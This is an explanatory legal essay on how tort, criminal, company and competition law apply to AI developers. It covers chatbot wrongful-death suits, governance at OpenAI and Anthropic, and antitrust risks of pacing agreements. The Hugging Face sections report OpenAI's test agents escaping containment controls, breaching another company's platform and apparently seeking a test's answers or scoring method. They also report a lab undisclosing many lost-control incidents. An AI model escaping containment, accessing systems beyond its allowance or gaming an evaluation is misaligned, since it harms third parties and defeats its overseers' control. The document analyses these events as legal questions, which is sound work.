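Someone already injured by an AI system can usually show standing to sue without proving that a disaster is coming, but they must prove that a particular company is responsible and that the law compensates their kind of loss. Most of the rules come from tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Each American state largely makes its own tort law.

### What a victim must prove

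To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a $1 million safeguard would have removed a 10 per cent chance of $50 million in damage, the expected loss was $5 million, so skipping the safeguard was careless.

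Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that it was foreseeable enough to make holding the defendant responsible fair. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, so a developer need not have predicted which sentence or server would be involved.

Under product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes, even if it was careful. The victim must prove a defect in how the maker built the product, designed it or warned about it. Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

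The purest form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where an injured person does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. Courts treat few activities this way, and AI development is not one of them.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Yes | No, but must prove a defect | No |
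| What else must the victim prove? | Duty, causation and loss | That the thing is a product, and that the defect caused the injury | That the activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the harm |
| Likely reply from a developer | Nobody could have foreseen this | Software is a service, or the user misused it | Many companies do this, and it is valuable |

Claimants usually plead several legal theories together. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence.

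### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

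In that ruling, the judge let the case continue without deciding whether the app was defective. She later refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review her reasoning.

Her distinction is also hard to apply, because a chatbot's harmful sentence is both expression and a result of how the company trained the chatbot. Claimants therefore point to features such as weak age checks or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. A California judge accepted a similar approach on 9 June 2026 when she upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports her finding that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content. The companies had relied on the First Amendment and section 230 of the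 Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Section 230 should help a chatbot company less, since its own model writes the answers.

A San Francisco court is handling 12 such suits against OpenAI together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion to combine them described eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against encouraging suicide. They plead this because breaching a safety statute can itself establish negligence.

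In those proceedings OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and National Law Review says this description would defeat the product claims if a court accepted it. The families could still sue for negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend mainly on causation.

Causation is hard to establish when a person makes the final decision. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company responded that his "misuse" of ChatGPT was to blame and that he had broken its terms by discussing suicide, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Batt and Dinçer work for a group that helped to file the complaint. Misuse is a good defence when nobody could have expected it, but a company that sells a conversational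 product to millions of people should expect some of them to talk about suicide.

The defence is stronger when a user harms somebody else. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in federal court. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The suits should probably fail if the gunman received only facts that any library holds, but they are much stronger if ChatGPT encouraged him, as one plaintiff alleges. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton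 (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Another federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, is also at an early stage. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while similar state proceedings continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

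The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but companies cannot claim for business losses.

### Developer, compute provider and customer

The developer is the most obvious defendant because it trains the model and decides which safeguards to include. A customer may share the blame. If a hospital connects a model to its prescription system against the developer's advice and nobody checks the results, a jury could find both the hospital and the developer careless and divide the responsibility. In California, each would still be liable for an injured patient's full financial loss, so the patient could collect it from whichever had the money.

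A company that rents out chips is much harder to hold liable, because it does not design the model and usually cannot see what the model is doing. Courts generally hold the supplier of a sound component liable only if the supplier took a substantial part in putting it into the defective product. In *Garcia*, the judge also let claims against Google proceed, but the complaint alleged that Google had helped to build the app's underlying model as well as supplying computing power. SpaceX would have a better defence than Google if Anthropic's models on Colossus caused harm, unless it learned of a danger and kept the chips running.

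Contracts can shift the loss between these companies. A developer commonly limits its liability to what the customer paid over the past year. A bank that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million through a faulty model could recover at most $2 million. Courts may refuse to apply such a cap to fraud or deliberate harm. The cap also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, so a person whose savings the model misdirected could sue the developer for the full loss.

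### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's platform over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its report of 26 August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that investigated the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, but on either account nobody at OpenAI chose the target.

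A negligence claim against OpenAI looks strong on whether the company took reasonable care. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and run models with offensive capabilities in a poorly contained environment. A company that tests whether a model can break into computers should guard against a break-in, even if the exact route surprised everyone. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

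Recovering money is harder. Hugging Face probably spent a good deal on investigators and repairs, but negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income without injury to a person or property. Hugging Face could argue that compromised servers are damaged property. The owners of the five datasets would have to show what the exposure cost them.

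Others might sue too. The agents used four accounts on four outside services, one to relay traffic and another to store data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. They first passed through an exposed connection that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI might try to shift part of the blame to that customer for leaving the connection exposed. Product liability would not help any of these victims much, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and one of them was unreleased.

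### Can a company hack without meaning to?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, would avoid the problem of financial loss because it lets a victim sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. But the victim must show a violation of the Act, and the relevant offences require that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, which is close to what OpenAI's critics allege.

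The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be guilty of a crime, but that the question is more complex when an AI agent acts. A company's intent normally comes from its employees and others who act for it. Software is not a legal person, so calling it an "agent" does not make it someone who acts for the company in this sense. If the software is only a tool, a court must look at what the people using it intended, and OpenAI's staff intended to keep the models inside the test.

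Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and compares the breach with the Morris worm, which graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. The worm spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had meant to access other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI's case differs because the company tried, however badly, to contain its agents.

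Intent would be easier to prove if engineers had seen the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained. The delay helps the company against a criminal charge but makes its monitoring look worse in a negligence suit. Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, but they would have to prove that someone believed an intrusion was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Knowing that agents sometimes escape suggests recklessness, which is not enough to establish wilful blindness.

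Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence. A recklessness offence seems reasonable for a company that ignores repeated escapes by its systems, but a negligence offence could send a security researcher to prison for an honest mistake.

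### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability to Hugging Face in a Californian court merely because no employee directed the attack.

AB 316 leaves most questions of liability open. A developer may still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another party was partly to blame. A defendant can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. The statute also doesn't make a chatbot a product or establish the intent that a computer-crime claim requires. A provider that only rents out chips could argue that it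 did not develop, modify or use the AI.

### The claims that followed

On 29 September, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court over the breach. It argued that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

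California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law. According to his complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the incidents were self-reported and were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the existence of the same problem at other laboratories is not a defence.

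Bonta wants court orders, the return of money, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. His claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to far larger penalties, because courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under California's consumer laws in 2022 for its marketing of surgical mesh.

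Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws, and Delaware has served the company with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). No criminal charges had been reported by early December. Hugging Face, which has the clearest claim to compensation, is not a plaintiff in either LASST's suit or California's.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

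Even perfect liability rules would fail for harms larger than a developer can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so by Judge Hand's test the developer should spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Its shareholders would lose money on a $3 billion safeguard, even though society would gain far more than that from it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

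A larger company has more to lose, but perhaps less than its valuation suggests. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Much of that value depends on expected future sales, which a catastrophe caused by Claude would probably destroy before the victims could collect. Executives have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their own survival, but they may still take risks they would refuse if their company had to pay the full cost.

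### Insurance, punitive damages and strict liability

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar remedy, since most drivers already have to carry it. It makes money available to victims, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices. It helps most with smaller companies. A $5 billion policy would give a developer worth $500 million eleven times as much money to cover claims, but would add only 5 per cent for a company worth $100 billion.

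Insurance for the full trillion dollars is probably unavailable at any price. At a 1 per cent annual risk, the premium would have to be at least $10 billion a year, half the hypothetical developer's turnover, and the insurer would need the full sum to pay the claim. Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing warns that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that the company may not be able to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Athrappully reported that the non-profits suing to freeze AI development quote the warning about the industry's capacity from a filing of 10 November.

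The insurance market supports such warnings, even though they tend to be gloomy because lawyers write them partly to protect a company from its own shareholders. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, or 0.03 per cent of a trillion dollars. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead, but such self-insurance leaves the company's total assets, and therefore its incentives, unchanged.

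Requiring insurance that nobody sells would in effect ban frontier AI development. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Above that, their liability ends and Congress decides what to do. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but the public would still bear the part of a trillion-dollar loss above the cap.

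The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophic risk while it still has money. In the example above, the company ignores $9 billion of expected harm. If the same carelessness has a 30 per cent chance of causing a small accident first, a $30 billion penalty for that accident would add the missing $9 billion to the company's expected costs, and the company could afford the penalty.

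American courts could not award anything like that under present law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. If Hugging Face proved $2 million in losses, punitive damages would be unlikely to exceed $18 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A statute could set fines for near misses instead, but the fines would depend on estimates of how close the agents came to a catastrophe, and experts' estimates would vary widely. Very large penalties would also encourage companies to hide their near misses, most of which regulators learn about from the companies themselves.

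Strict liability would at least end arguments about whether a developer's testing met a professional standard that does not yet exist. It would also give the developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, which negligence law does only weakly because a careful company pays nothing. Critics object that a developer would pay for all the harm its models do while receiving only part of the benefit, and so might hold back useful products. That objection has some force for a general chatbot that millions of people use in ways the developer cannot control, but little for an internal test of hacking agents, where the developer chooses the model, the safeguards and when to start. If the law also covered financial loss, strict liability for such tests would have made OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's losses without a dispute over intent or care, though it would not have raised the limit on what any company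 can pay.

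## Company law, public promises and competition law

Companies bear most damages and fines, while the people who run them usually keep their jobs and wealth. Company law can bind those people more directly, but it gives directors and shareholders most of the power to restrain them.

### Directors, founders and shareholders

A company's directors appoint its chief executive and can dismiss them. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The first requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the second to act in good faith and not for private gain. But under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess an honest and informed decision, even a disastrous one. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

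Directors are more exposed to liability if they never looked for the danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that never asked about escaped AI agents would be open to the same claim. But a shareholder brings such a suit on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its models harmed.

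Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose. This duty lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to, since they can defend almost any honest decision as a balance of the three.

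People affected by a Delaware public benefit corporation cannot sue over how it balances their interests against profit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can, which means $20 billion of shares if the company is worth $1 trillion. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. If Anthropic listed, many more investors could sue, although some of them may complain that the company cares too much about safety.

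Shareholders can also replace the directors, unless a founder holds most of the votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder controls the company with just over 9 per cent of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares of this kind. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company bar shareholders with less than 3 per cent of its shares from suing on its behalf. A 3 per cent stake in SpaceX is worth about $53 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation that Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) gives for the company's listing in June.

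Investors who dislike these terms can refuse to buy, but many own shares through funds that track an index. Cravath reports that Nasdaq now admits some newly listed companies to its main index after as few as 15 trading days, while the S&P 500 still requires them to wait a year and show a profit.

A chief executive without voting control is easier to remove, but the removal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, during an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues.

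### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2024 it planned to remove its business from the non-profit's oversight. Delaware and California could intervene because their attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) cites a similar power over out-of-state charities that hold assets in California.

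After more than a year of talks, the two attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. OpenAI made these commitments to Delaware:

- The non-profit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
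- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the board of the business.

The critics' group Not For Private Gain said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the first plan. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the group still considered the mission-only duty the most important of 20 concessions.

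That duty applies only once somebody has classified a decision as a matter of safety, so a director who thinks of a launch date as a commercial question may never apply it. The two boards can also have mostly the same members. California requires most directors of the business to be independent, but *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a forum post, points out that the board of the business judges for itself whether a director's other interests compromise their independence. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business.

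Money may also influence the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It received a stake of about 26 per cent in the business, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion it could have spent on its charitable work.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict because its trustees own no shares in the company. As Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust cannot stop a release itself and has to rely on the directors it chooses to do so. A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but it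 also allows shareholders to weaken the trust.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body that protects the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Its financial stake | About 26 per cent in October 2025 | None |
| Power over the board | Appoints and removes all directors | Chooses some directors, rising to a majority |
| Power over releases | Its committee can halt one | None directly |
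| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, profit and those affected |
| Public official with agreed oversight | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None |

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper, mainly because two public officials can enforce it. It did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents, but its most specific power is over releases.

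### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose himself by suing the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of its founding agreement (Metz and Rocha, *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*). He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late.

No court therefore decided whether the founders' early promises were legally enforceable, whether OpenAI broke them, or whether a judge could undo a restructuring that two attorneys general had accepted. Musk called the reason for his defeat "a calendar technicality". Deadlines for suing have a purpose, because memories fade and, in this case, investors had meanwhile put billions of dollars into OpenAI. But they work badly when a company drifts from its mission over several years, because the deadline may have passed by the time a founder has enough evidence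 to sue. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who can still enforce the 2025 commitments.

### When a public promise becomes binding

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and whether they hack other systems, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

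A promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and usually only the parties can enforce it. The government gave the six companies nothing, so the accord is almost certainly not a contract. A customer could make the four layers contractually binding by writing them into a purchase agreement, and Arnold & Porter warns that this could also bind suppliers that never signed the accord. If the customer is the US government, a supplier that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

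Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about something important to them. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support a claim. But if a company falsely says that an independent auditor examines every training run, and it knew this was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, shareholders who relied on the statement and lost money could sue. BP paid $525 million in 2012 to settle the SEC's charge that it had understated how much oil was leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents is of the same type, and a listed company facing such an allegation could expect investors to sue as well.

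The law on deceptive practices protects customers by letting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In such an investigation, the FTC can demand documents and testimony, which could show whether a developer's public statements matched its internal reports.

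The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, often by agreement, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 to settle privacy charges, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That sum would be a quarter of the hypothetical developer's annual turnover, and is far more than any penalty in the state laws on safety frameworks.

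If the hypothetical developer signed the accord and never hired an auditor, the FTC would first have to show that the developer had misled its customers. The developer could say that it had only announced a plan. It could not say this if it had told customers on its website that an auditor was already at work.

The accord may also have effects its signatories did not intend. Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary standards can influence what counts as reasonable care, so an injured person could cite the accord against a developer that skipped one of its layers. A board committee that receives regular reports of escaped agents will find it harder to claim, in a suit like *Marchand*, that it was not informed.

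### Can competition law limit control of computing power?

American competition law, called antitrust, allows a company to be a monopoly and to charge high prices. But Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that even a monopolist rarely has to do business with its competitors. If SpaceX tried to give Grok an advantage by cancelling Anthropic's contract, Anthropic would first have to show that SpaceX had monopoly power over computing. It would probably fail, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power.

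ChatGPT users have also tried to challenge these supply deals, claiming that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send their claims to private arbitration.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think antitrust suits are too slow and too narrow for this industry. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* they divide it into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find the first two highly concentrated. By their figures, Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics chips, and three companies dominated the cloud. They would borrow rules that governments have long applied to railways and utilities:

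- Structural separation would forbid one company to own two layers. SpaceX could own Colossus or develop Grok, but not both.
- Open access and non-discrimination rules would make a cloud provider serve all customers on equal terms, so it couldn't cut off a developer for competing with it.
- Regulators could limit prices or set standards of service.
- A public option would be a government-run supply of computing power, open to universities and small companies.
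- In a cooperative, the users would own the provider.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that its supply chain is fairly stable even though the models are not. They also argue that the industry's structure already harms innovation, because a company that owns several layers of that chain can favour its own products. They doubt that freely published models will solve the problem, because those models run on chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers.

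These replies are mostly convincing about competition, but they don't settle whether more competition would make AI safer. A separated cloud company would have no model of its own to favour, and an open-access rule would stop one billionaire from switching off a rival. But the same rule might force the provider to serve a developer whose safety practices alarmed it, unless the law let it refuse on defined safety grounds. If cheaper and fairer access brought ten more developers to the frontier, each would have less time to test its models before a rival released something better. Separation could also break up useful combinations, such as Google's design of chips specifically for training its models. A non-discrimination rule with a safety exception seems the best of these proposals, because it would limit a provider's arbitrary power without redesigning the industry.

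### Agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which is a problem for developers who want to slow down together. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction of output, which is illegal per se if limiting output is the agreement's only purpose. An agreement to share safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be much safer.

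Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, claiming that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

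European law presents a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust fumes. An agreement between AI developers would differ in holding back a more dangerous technology rather than a safer one. EU law can exempt agreements that bring technical progress and share the benefit with consumers, but the developers would have to prove that theirs did.

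Dario Amodei proposed coordinated pacing in an essay on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four subscribers sued in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google illegally agreed to slow development, making the subscriptions less valuable. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of the essay, and that senior AI employees had signed a statement in July. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to competitors deciding together "that competition is too dangerous". That phrase from the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,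 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, closely follows the engineers' case.

SpaceX's AI unit tried to leave the joint case and arbitrate its part separately. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the other defendants. The ruling did not decide whether there was an unlawful agreement.

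The plaintiffs must show that the companies committed themselves to a common plan. Agreeing with an essay does not amount to conspiring with its author, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", but in the post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), he promised only to admit independent evaluators and set no speed, limit on computing power or date. OpenAI's later pause in training had a separate explanation, an incident involving its own agent. The July statement asked governments to act, and the First Amendment largely protects competitors who lobby together.

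Public statements can still be evidence of a secret deal. In 2015 passengers accused four US airlines of using public talk about "discipline" to coordinate a limit on flights. A judge let the case go ahead, and two of the airlines later paid a total of $60 million to settle. The AI suit looks weak if the posts are the only evidence, but it would become serious if the plaintiffs found private messages in which the companies agreed on a cap. Courts triple damages in antitrust cases, so if a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $360 million.

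### Exemptions

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put an antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Altman said developers could start without one.

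Officials of both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use them to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance.

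| Form of protection | Who provides it | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, like the 2014 statement on sharing cyber threats | Justice Department and FTC | None directly, though it may persuade a judge |
| Letter about one proposed agreement | Justice Department or FTC | The same |
| Filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying both agencies | Rule of reason, and no tripling of damages |
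| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, with the attorney general's approval | A defence for conduct the agreement covers |
| New exemption | Congress | A complete defence, if Congress says so |

Kanter is right about sharing information on attacks or testing methods, but less convincing about a joint limit on training, the measure Amodei considers most useful. Guidance would not make such a limit legally safe, because subscribers can sue even if the Justice Department does not object. The cooperative research statute protects joint research but generally not agreements to restrict the members' other research.

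The Defense Production Act is a better fit for an agreement among AI companies to slow down than it first appears. In 2020, the government used the Act's provision on voluntary agreements to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Unlike most of the Act, that provision does not expire. The attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. President Trump would also have to approve the agreement, and he has rejected the idea.

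A new exemption could meet much of Ferguson's concern if it required officials to approve each agreement, publish it and end it after a year or two, and if it did not cover any discussion of prices or customers. The leading companies might still choose a limit that suited them, such as a cap on computing power just above what they already use. A limit set by Congress would need no exemption, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and it would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement.

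## Export licences and rented computing power

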